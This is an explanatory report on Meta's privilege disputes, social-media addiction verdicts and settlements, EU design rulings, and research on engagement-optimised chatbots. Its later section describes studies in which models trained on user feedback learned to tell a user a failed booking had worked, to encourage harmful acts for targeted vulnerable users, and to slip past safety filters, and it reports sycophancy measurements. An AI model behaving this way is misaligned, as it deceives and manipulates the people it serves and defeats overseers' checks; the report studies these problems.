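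This test is hard to apply when a message has two purposes. In *Facebook, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the Ninth Circuit has not settled whether legal advice must be "the" primary purpose or only "a" primary purpose. Suppose a lawyer tells a researcher to drop a survey question because the answers would help the plaintiffs and cause bad publicity. The message could be privileged under the looser "a" standard, but under the stricter one a judge would have to decide which motive mattered more. David Levine, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the distinction tends to be a "judgment call".

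Gonzalez Rogers did accept Meta's privilege claim over one exhibit, which was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion. She also explained how a jury could hear about changes made after privileged advice. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change report A and the company publishes the changed version as A1, the conversation can stay secret, but the researcher can still testify about what A contained. Kang's order that Meta produce earlier versions had a similar effect.

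Her view of lawyers' comments on research conflicts with the Los Angeles ruling, which treats advice on how to direct and describe research as privileged. It would also let plaintiffs obtain many such comments without proving fraud, because they need the crime-fraud exception only for privileged communications. The four disputed documents might be harder to obtain this way. According to the District, the first two relay advice from outside counsel, and a judge may be less willing to classify an outside law firm's warning about litigation as business advice.

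She also doubted that Sattizahn's evidence belonged in the trial, because he had studied virtual reality and the states were suing over Instagram and Facebook. His account may show how Meta's lawyers treated research in general, but it does not establish that they treated the Instagram studies the same way.

### How much Meta had withheld

The dispute over Meta's privilege claims extended far beyond the four documents before the courts. In March 2026, school districts and state attorneys general said they would seek sanctions because Meta had removed more than 73,841 documents from its privilege logs and produced them months after the deadline (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*).

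The dispute continued during the Oakland trial. In August, Gonzalez Rogers called a Meta in-house lawyer "absolutely wrong" about the standard for privilege, Law360 reported. A few days later, the states revealed that in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before it reached Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. The lawyers did this to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri told the jury, "this is all news to me".

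The states settled the next day, but the lawsuits by families and school districts continued. In September the judge ordered Meta to re-review its privilege claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that plaintiffs' lawyers had described a "culture of privilege abuse" and mentioned Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used in privilege logs. The hats do not show that anyone withheld a document improperly.

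In October, Meta agreed to a wider review under Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge. The review must cover at least 20,000 documents a week on average and finish by 30 December. Meta had reversed its decision to withhold or redact for about 93% of the documents reviewed by mid-November, according to the plaintiffs' filing described in *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions* (Lozano, 2026). The figure might fall if Meta began with its weakest claims. It also counts a document with one redacted line the same as one withheld completely. But Segal has been checking samples of what Meta still wants to withhold, and the plaintiffs say she has found more that it should release.

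The plaintiffs asked for sanctions on 13 November. They want the judge to tell jurors that Meta withheld records, limit how far Meta can object to the newly released evidence, and make it pay their legal costs. Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith and that the plaintiffs are turning routine disputes into an advantage at trial. Gonzalez Rogers is due to hear the arguments on 14 December.

Privilege claims can help a company even if it eventually drops them. The new records arrived more than 18 months after the original deadlines and about three months before a trial set for February 2027. The plaintiffs' lawyers had already questioned many witnesses under oath without being able to ask about those records.

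### The tobacco precedent

Lawyers' control over research was also an issue in lawsuits against cigarette makers. In 1992, in *Haines v. Liggett Group*, a federal judge in New Jersey applied the crime-fraud exception to documents about industry-funded research that lawyers had helped to direct. An appeals court set his order aside the same year, holding that a judge who weighs evidence on whether to remove a company's privilege must first let the company present its own evidence and argument. Meta's supporters make much the same argument against Williams's refusal to consider sworn statements.

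The later judgment in *United States v. Philip Morris* is more favourable to Meta's critics. In 2006, after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades and that their lawyers had been central to the deception. She found that the lawyers had told scientists which research to undertake, vetted their papers, carried out policies of destroying documents and made baseless claims of legal privilege.

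Some of this conduct resembles what the Meta researchers' messages describe. But Kessler ruled on a full trial record and found fraud, including the destruction of documents. Williams found only probable cause, based on four documents, and Kang found that the earlier versions still existed. The comparison is a reason to investigate how Meta's lawyers influenced its research, but we cannot predict from it what an investigation would find.

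### Careful wording and the incentive not to know

Lawyers have good reasons to comment on research reports. The Chamber and NetChoice give the example of an employee who writes "this is negligence". The employee may not be qualified to reach that legal conclusion, and a plaintiff can present it to a jury as the company's own view. Lawyers also advise staff to mark speculation as speculation. A lawyer could have corrected the incomplete headline on Instagram's "one in three teen girls" slide.

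A correction of that kind makes a document more accurate, and a company could explain it without mentioning lawsuits. Williams describes different advice in Documents 1 and 2, where lawyers objected to the text because government investigators could use it, not because it was wrong. They may still have been right to object if the text was speculation about teenagers' vulnerability, but if it was a sound summary of what Meta knew, removing it would have left later readers less well informed. Comparing the versions should help plaintiffs tell which it was.

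Meta's supporters also argue that narrowing privilege would do harm. According to the Chamber and NetChoice, companies that cannot count on confidentiality will stop asking lawyers for advice or will censor themselves more than a lawyer would recommend. They add that plaintiffs, who have few documents of their own to produce, could use privilege disputes to push companies into settling weak cases. *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*, from LCJ, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, argues along similar lines that the exception should apply only to clients who retained a lawyer to further a crime or fraud. These predictions are plausible, but the Chamber and NetChoice support theirs with court rulings and legal commentary rather than evidence of how companies have behaved.

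It is less clear that exposing lawyers' advice would deter research itself. Privilege never protected the findings, so a company that fears them has a reason to avoid the research even if its lawyers' emails stay confidential. Sattizahn claims that lawyers stopped studies because the data would be "risky" to have, even though Meta was claiming privilege very widely at the time. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports a related argument that a Meta data analyst made to a Tennessee jury in August 2026. He said the company should not publish its user research because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, as he had seen happen after a famous leak. The reaction to the "one in three" slide gives him some support. But he was arguing against publishing research, not against doing it, and Meta could answer misreadings by publishing the full method with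 the results.

Privilege can also keep information from the people inside a company who need it. Under Kang's remedy, the original slides survive and plaintiffs can eventually read them, but this does not help an executive who sees only the edited version when deciding how to protect teenagers. If Mosseri did not know that lawyers had removed data from a safety presentation, he could not have asked for the data or acted on it.

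Keeping every version also doesn't help when lawyers stop a study before it starts. An old proposal can show that researchers wanted to ask teenagers a question, but there would be no answers to examine. Under the Los Angeles ruling, the lawyers' advice not to ask would also stay secret, though plaintiffs could tell the jury that Meta had dropped the question.

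## What trials, settlements and regulators have established about addictive design

Internal research can help convince a jury that a company knew of a danger, but plaintiffs also have to show that the law makes the company responsible for it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for how they designed their products. In August, most US states settled with Meta, and the European Commission has told Meta and TikTok that their designs appear to break EU law.

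### Suing over a product's design

In US law, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if it built every unit as planned. A lawnmower without a blade guard is a standard example. Plaintiffs apply this idea to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, like counts and recommender systems, arguing that the companies could have chosen safer versions. They usually add that the companies failed to warn users of the risks.

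Plaintiffs sue over design partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If a girl sues Instagram because a stranger's post about fasting made her ill, Section 230 will normally defeat her claim, but if she sues because Instagram kept sending her notifications at two in the morning, her claim does not depend on what anyone posted.

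The First Amendment, which protects free speech, sets a second limit. In the Los Angeles case, YouTube's lawyers argued that an attack on likes, notifications and curated feeds "directly targeted speech", according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). The argument is strongest for feeds, because choosing which posts to show resembles an editor's work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's use of its own content standards to shape a feed as protected expression. The Court left open whether this protection extends to feeds that respond only to how users behave, a description that closely fits pure engagement ranking.

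Courts have begun to rule on addictive design, mostly against the companies. According to PPC Land, the highest court in Massachusetts held in April 2026 that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta, and a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

Design is still hard to separate from content, because infinite scroll only holds people's attention if the posts interest them. One test of a claim is whether the company could fix the problem without changing which posts people see. It could stop notifications at night or add page breaks to a feed and keep every post available in the same order. But if it gave less weight to predicted comments when ranking posts, some posts would reach fewer people. The design theory therefore fits notifications and autoplay better than ranking, although ranking probably does more to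 determine what a teenager sees.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first bellwether trial concerned Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which reached confidential settlements with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and should have warned that their products could harm young users (Claims Journal, *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026).

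Jurors also had to decide whether the companies' negligence had caused her harm. Under California law, the negligence had to be a *substantial factor*, meaning more than a trivial contribution, but not the only cause. K.G.M. testified that she had started using social media sites when she was as young as six. Jess Nall, a litigator who defends technology companies, said in an interview for *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* (Gioino, 2026) that the companies have long argued that nobody can prove causation when young people use several platforms at once.

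That objection has some force, since two other platforms had been defendants in the same case. But the substantial-factor test allows a harm to have several causes. The deactivation experiments could not have settled the question for either side, because they estimate an average effect across thousands of people, and the jury had to decide what had happened to one person. Because the verdict concerns only that person, it is not evidence of how many other teenagers Instagram or YouTube has harmed.

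The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. It also found that both companies had acted with *malice*, which in California can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, and added $3 million in punitive damages with roughly the same split. Meta's share of the $6 million total is about $4.2 million and YouTube's about $1.8 million. These amounts are small for both companies, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and 3,000 awards of the same size would total $18 billion.

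Both companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One of YouTube's arguments was that no evidence showed it had actually believed its service was harming young people. Kuhl denied the motions on 9 June. She held that Section 230 does not address companies' design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she also rejected the free speech argument.

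An instruction to ignore content is hard to follow when the product is a stream of posts, and this may be the companies' best argument on appeal. Meta expects a higher court to reverse the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. By July both companies were appealing, as 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported. The appeal could matter more than the verdict because a published appellate decision would bind trial judges across California.

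### New Mexico's case about predators

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each violation. New Mexico's case was mainly about whether Meta had protected children from sexual predators and told the truth about child safety. The verdict is therefore poor evidence that engagement-optimised feeds damage mental health, although news reports often pair it with the Los Angeles verdict.

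After the verdict, a New Mexico court ordered Meta on 6 August to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, PPC Land reports. That averages about three hours a day, but because the limit is monthly, a teenager could spend ten hours on the app on a Sunday and use it less later in the month.

### Settlements before the second trial

Kuhl had combined two more lawsuits for the next Los Angeles trial. S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, said that heavy use of Snapchat and other platforms had contributed to their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled with S.J. in October and with K.D.B. about a week later, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). TikTok and YouTube had also settled. Snap was the last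 remaining defendant, and the plaintiffs' lawyers announced an agreement with it on 2 November, during jury selection.

All these settlements are confidential, so the public does not know what the companies paid or how strong they thought the evidence was. A company may settle to avoid bad publicity even if the case against it is weak, or because the case is strong and could lead to a large award. Bellwether trials are meant to help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth, and the only public figure of this kind from Los Angeles is still the $6 million awarded to K.G.M.

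School districts are suing too, mainly to recover money they say they have spent dealing with pupils' problems. Their claims are pending in the federal litigation and in state courts, and Meta's settlement with the states does not release them. A trial in the federal litigation is set for February 2027.

### What Meta agreed with the states

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026), although several of the states' announcements that day describe it as awaiting court approval. She issued a *consent judgment*, a court order whose terms the two sides have negotiated. It took effect on 27 August. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

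The terms apply to Instagram and Facebook users under 18 in the participating states and territories:

- **Time limit.** Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps. Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count.
- **Night block.** Feeds, Stories and Reels are unavailable from midnight to 6 a.m., though messaging still works.
- **Notifications.** Meta mutes most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year. Messages still come through during school hours.
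- **Pauses.** The apps interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their daily total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- **Feed.** Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Meta must offer it when it identifies a new teenage account and then every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off.
- **Autoplay.** Teenagers can switch it off, and parents can require them to.
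- **Social comparison.** Meta hides like counts by default and disables cosmetic-surgery filters.

Only a supervising parent can loosen the time limit. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) adds that Meta will keep its existing private-account defaults. The company must also keep interrupting repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable individually but may do harm in quantity, such as those about dieting or physiques. Meta's researchers had found that teenagers who felt bad about their bodies saw more such posts.

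These measures work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. It must start checking ages within a year, and PPC Land reports the accuracy targets from the filed agreement. If Meta uses an outside company's method, that method may mistake for adults no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For Meta's own methods, the limits are at first 7% and 14%. Because the targets cover only this kind of mistake, Meta has a reason to treat users of uncertain age as teenagers until they prove they are adults.

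An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. Meta can withhold privileged material from the auditor, so disputes about its lawyers' advice could continue during the audit. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it.

The settlement's effects are still unknown. The pauses and the chronological feed are due in late December, and most of the other changes in late February 2027. The two-hour limit will mainly affect heavy users. Meta's 2022 milestones for Instagram put average daily use at 46 minutes in 2026, although that figure includes adults. The night block may matter more for the average user.

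### The money, and why part of it depends on rivals

The published totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land added up the amounts in the filed exhibits:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Only if rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Ten annual payments to the states | $11,657 million | $5,024 million |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $75 million | none |
| Separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' data | $459 million | none |
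| **Total** | **$12,191 million** | **$5,024 million** |

The maximum is therefore about $17.2 billion, close to the $17.1 billion that most states announced. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion, probably mostly because it includes Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Of Meta's total, $12.7 billion is guaranteed. The guaranteed annual payment of about $1.17 billion is less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter rate.

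If rivals accept comparable rules, Meta's own limits also become stricter:

| | Meta alone | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these limits last | Five years | Ten years |

A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day. One who already spends an hour on each app would lose nothing.

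Meta names only TikTok and YouTube as the rivals, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds Snapchat. PPC Land's account of the filed agreement explains the difference. All three must follow comparable rules on time limits, night blocks and age checks before Meta's stricter limits apply. Meta owes the extra $5 billion only if rivals with annual profits above $10 billion also owe the states comparable sums. Snap earns far less than that, so it counts for the rules but not for the matching payments.

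Meta's stated reason is that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The deactivation trials support this, since people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The condition also binds Meta's rivals. As Nall pointed out, it fits the company's defence in court because it implies that teenagers' problems come from many platforms.

The states now have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. They also have a reason not to offer Snap, TikTok or YouTube more lenient terms, because a state that does so has to relax Meta's as well. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) suggests that Google and TikTok may prefer to pay and change their products now instead of facing lawsuits later. Gioino contrasts this pressure on Meta's competitors with the 1998 tobacco settlement, which protected the manufacturers that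 signed by reducing their payments if they lost market share to companies that had not.

AI chatbots do not count as rivals under the agreement, however much time teenagers spend on them. If teenagers move from Instagram to a companion app because of the limits, the stricter rules can still take effect without covering that app.

### Objections to the settlement

Infinite scroll remains, a criticism Jennifer King of Stanford made to Bansal and Hendrix. The pauses are a partial substitute for removing it, but TikTok's prompt after 60 minutes cut average use by only a minute and a half. The two-hour limit should work better than a prompt because teenagers cannot dismiss it on their own. But the exemption for long videos weakens the limit and gives Meta an incentive to steer teenagers towards longer videos before they reach it.

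The chronological feed may reach few people. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University says that few users change default settings and that many dislike chronological feeds. She would have preferred to let users choose the subjects and people they see. The 2020 trial of chronological feeds partly supports her, since those feeds contained more untrustworthy content. Regular reminders and parents' power to impose the feed should raise take-up, but making it the default would have raised it much more.

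Critics also say that the settlement leaves too much to parents. This applies to autoplay and the chronological feed, where nothing changes unless a parent or teenager acts, but less to the time limit and the night block, which stay on unless a parent removes them. Teenagers may try to pose as their own parents, and Meta has promised better checks that a supervising "parent" is an adult and limits on how many accounts one person can supervise.

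The full audit reports will be confidential, but the auditor must publish a summary of each, including its recommendations and whether Meta adopted them. Parents will therefore learn whether Meta is complying, but researchers may not get the numbers they need to test whether the changes improve teenagers' sleep or mood. PPC Land expects the first summary to be more than a year away. Meta has promised to set up an independent research foundation and share data with it, though the agreement does not require this.

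The free speech objection to the settlement is that states used it to obtain what they could not have obtained by law. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology fears that Meta will collect more data about all its users to check their ages, though the agreement requires it to delete data collected solely for age checks once it no longer needs them. Ruane also worries that limits on sexual content could keep teenagers from information about reproductive health or LGBTQ identity. But she told Jackson that the settlement largely resolves the constitutional questions because both sides agreed to it. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing the companies, likewise said that private parties "can do what they want."

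This argument would be stronger if both parties were private. One side is 51 governments, and the four states at trial were seeking about $200 billion, according to Calvert. Meta could afford to fight and chose not to, but the teenagers whose access it will restrict had no say, and Ruane doubts they can challenge the settlement.

Some critics think the settlement was too lenient on Meta. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, calculated that New Mexico's judgments come to about $445 per resident, compared with $40 or $50 for the national settlement. EPIC, a privacy group, says the settlement does not address the data practices behind the harm. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, welcomed the protections but would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more evidence. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement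 with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had been due to testify. The settlement brought changes sooner than a verdict and years of appeals would have, but it ended the trial before a jury could decide whether Meta had deceived the public.

### European action on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces it, can act if a company does this badly. Unlike K.G.M., the Commission does not have to prove that a particular feature made a particular person ill.

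In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law. It said infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. On 10 July, the Commission announced a similar preliminary finding against Meta over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

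The European Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". These changes would go further than the American settlement, which leaves infinite scroll alone, makes switching off autoplay optional and does not change the weights in the ranking score. They would also protect adults. But the settlement is a binding order, while the Commission's finding is a step in an investigation. *EU threatens Meta with hefty fine over 'addictive design'* (Taha, 2026) reports that Meta rejects the accusations and can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. A fine could reach 6% of annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue.

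The most recent step concerns ranking. On 6 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole" effect, in which users who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more and more of them. The Commission can consider the videos together with the system that repeats them, but an American jury that had to ignore content would struggle with this complaint, because the alleged harm comes from the combination.

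European law may be less clear than these announcements suggest. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Meta finding contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, supports the Commission's action but wants binding rules on design. With such rules, companies would know in advance which features they may use, whereas the Commission now has to make its case against each platform separately.

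## What experiments and surveys show about chatbots tuned to please and retain users

The lawsuits and regulators' findings so far mostly concern social media. Chatbot companies can train their models on users' reactions, and some researchers have studied how this changes the models. Others have given people different chatbots and measured the effects. Most of this research is on general assistants such as ChatGPT, and the rest is on companion apps, which offer users a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to.

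### Training a companion app to keep people talking

In 2023, the company behind the companion app Chai published an early experiment, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Its researchers started with GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then used logs of past conversations to train a reward model, which scores possible replies. Whenever someone sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself stayed the same, so any change in users' behaviour came from how the app selected replies.

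Chai tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none:

| The app chose the reply most likely to | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| get another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| avoid a request for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

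The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Avoiding annoying replies brought more users back, though they hardly talked for longer. By the test Kleinberg and colleagues suggest for social media, a change that increases both session length and return visits looks like a better product. But their model leaves out habit, and Chai did not measure whether its users were better off.

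Star ratings were a poor training signal. About 84% of ratings were the top score, and a model trained on ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%. This helps explain why a company might prefer to train on what users do.

The paper is rough, and some results still have "X%" in place of a number. Its abstract gives a 70% increase in conversation length, but the largest figure in the main text is about 54%, and part of that increase came from switching to a different chatbot.

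### How training on feedback can produce manipulation

Choosing among four drafts limits how far replies can drift. Repeated training does not, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed with simulated users. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. The training then worked as follows:

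1. The model answers many simulated users. Its replies vary a little at random, so some are slightly more indulgent than others.
2. Another language model plays the users and gives particularly good or bad replies a thumbs up or down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model answers the next batch of users, and the process repeats.

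Nobody instructs the model to manipulate anyone. If indulgent replies earn more approval, each round starts from a more indulgent model than the last. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme:

| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
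| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after doing it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use, so the researchers repeated the first situation with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others sensible advice.

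An example shows why. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 980 approve only of honest advice and 20 only of encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice gets 980 approvals, and encouraging everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000. It gains the 20 extra approvals without losing any of the other 980, so training keeps pushing it towards them.

In most runs, the model could recognise the users it targeted from background notes describing them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that targeting also emerged without these descriptions. A real chatbot that remembers past conversations would have many other clues.

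Researchers tried two safeguards during training, the first of which was to mix in standard safety examples. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice, but the model scored better on public safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

The second safeguard used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. When the filter caught lies about bookings, the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, such as by mentioning bad weather in New York. In the personal-problem and political situations, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

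Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem too. When only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Google's Gemma 2 models, including one that was more than three times as large, developed similar behaviour. But the experiment involved no real users, and the researchers describe their setup for advice on risky acts as unrealistic. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if a few users reward it, but it does not show that any company's chatbot has learned to do this.

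### How often chatbots flatter

Outsiders rarely know which signals a company trains on, but they can measure how its chatbot behaves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and several open models. The researchers gave them about 11,600 requests and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

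On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful conduct, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature.

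These rates leave out replies that did not clearly approve or disapprove. The typical model gave a clear reply to only 885 of the 3,027 general requests. If 87% of those replies endorsed the user, then about a quarter of all its replies did. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Another weakness of the Reddit test is that readers had condemned every writer, so any disagreement with the readers counted as sycophancy, even if the model had simply judged the quarrel differently. But the result held up when the researchers replaced the Reddit verdicts with judgements from paid online workers. All 11 models belong to the generation of GPT-4o, which newer systems have since overtaken, so these rates may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

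Besides flattery, chatbots can keep people talking through *relationship-seeking*, which includes simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things, and showing signs of personal investment in the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. Training on user ratings could explain the rise, but so could companies deliberately choosing a warmer tone.

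### What one agreeable conversation does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults to find out what sycophantic replies do to people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in the position of someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or criticised it. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both outcomes use a scale from 1 to 7:

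| Effect of agreeable replies compared with critical ones | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat was closest to ordinary use of a general assistant. It had the smallest effects, though a shift of a full point after one conversation is still substantial. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received agreeable ones.

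Participants preferred the agreeable replies, which made them less willing to apologise. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Training a chatbot on these ratings would make it more agreeable. Williams and colleagues found a stronger form of this effect, but with simulated rather than real users.

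Neither using a cold, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgement, although people trusted the reply less when told. Labels and a more formal style are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, and many participants described agreeable replies as "fair" or "honest".

The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so critical replies may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. They also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. In the live chat, the researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, and some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

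### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to study longer use. It included 981 adults, whose average age was 40. They talked to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups.

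The engaging voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. But among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those using either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those using text. On a five-point scale of dependence, the difference was 0.11 points for the engaging voice and 0.07 for the neutral one. This is evidence that a more human-sounding chatbot does not necessarily create more dependence.

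These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the voice affected how long people used the chatbot. Six minutes a day was unusually long for someone typing but average for someone talking to the engaging voice. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with average voice users, which partly undoes the random assignment.

The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users. People who talked for longer with the neutral-voice chatbot socialised less with others and showed more signs of compulsive use than comparable text users. People assigned to personal topics finished slightly lonelier (by 0.03 on a four-point scale) than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

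Across all groups, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use, so this result does not show that heavier use caused these outcomes. A person who had a bad month might have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

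Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or holidays.

Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Most participants had never used a companion app. Those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end, though they may have been more inclined to dependence from the start.

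### A model that acts like a friend

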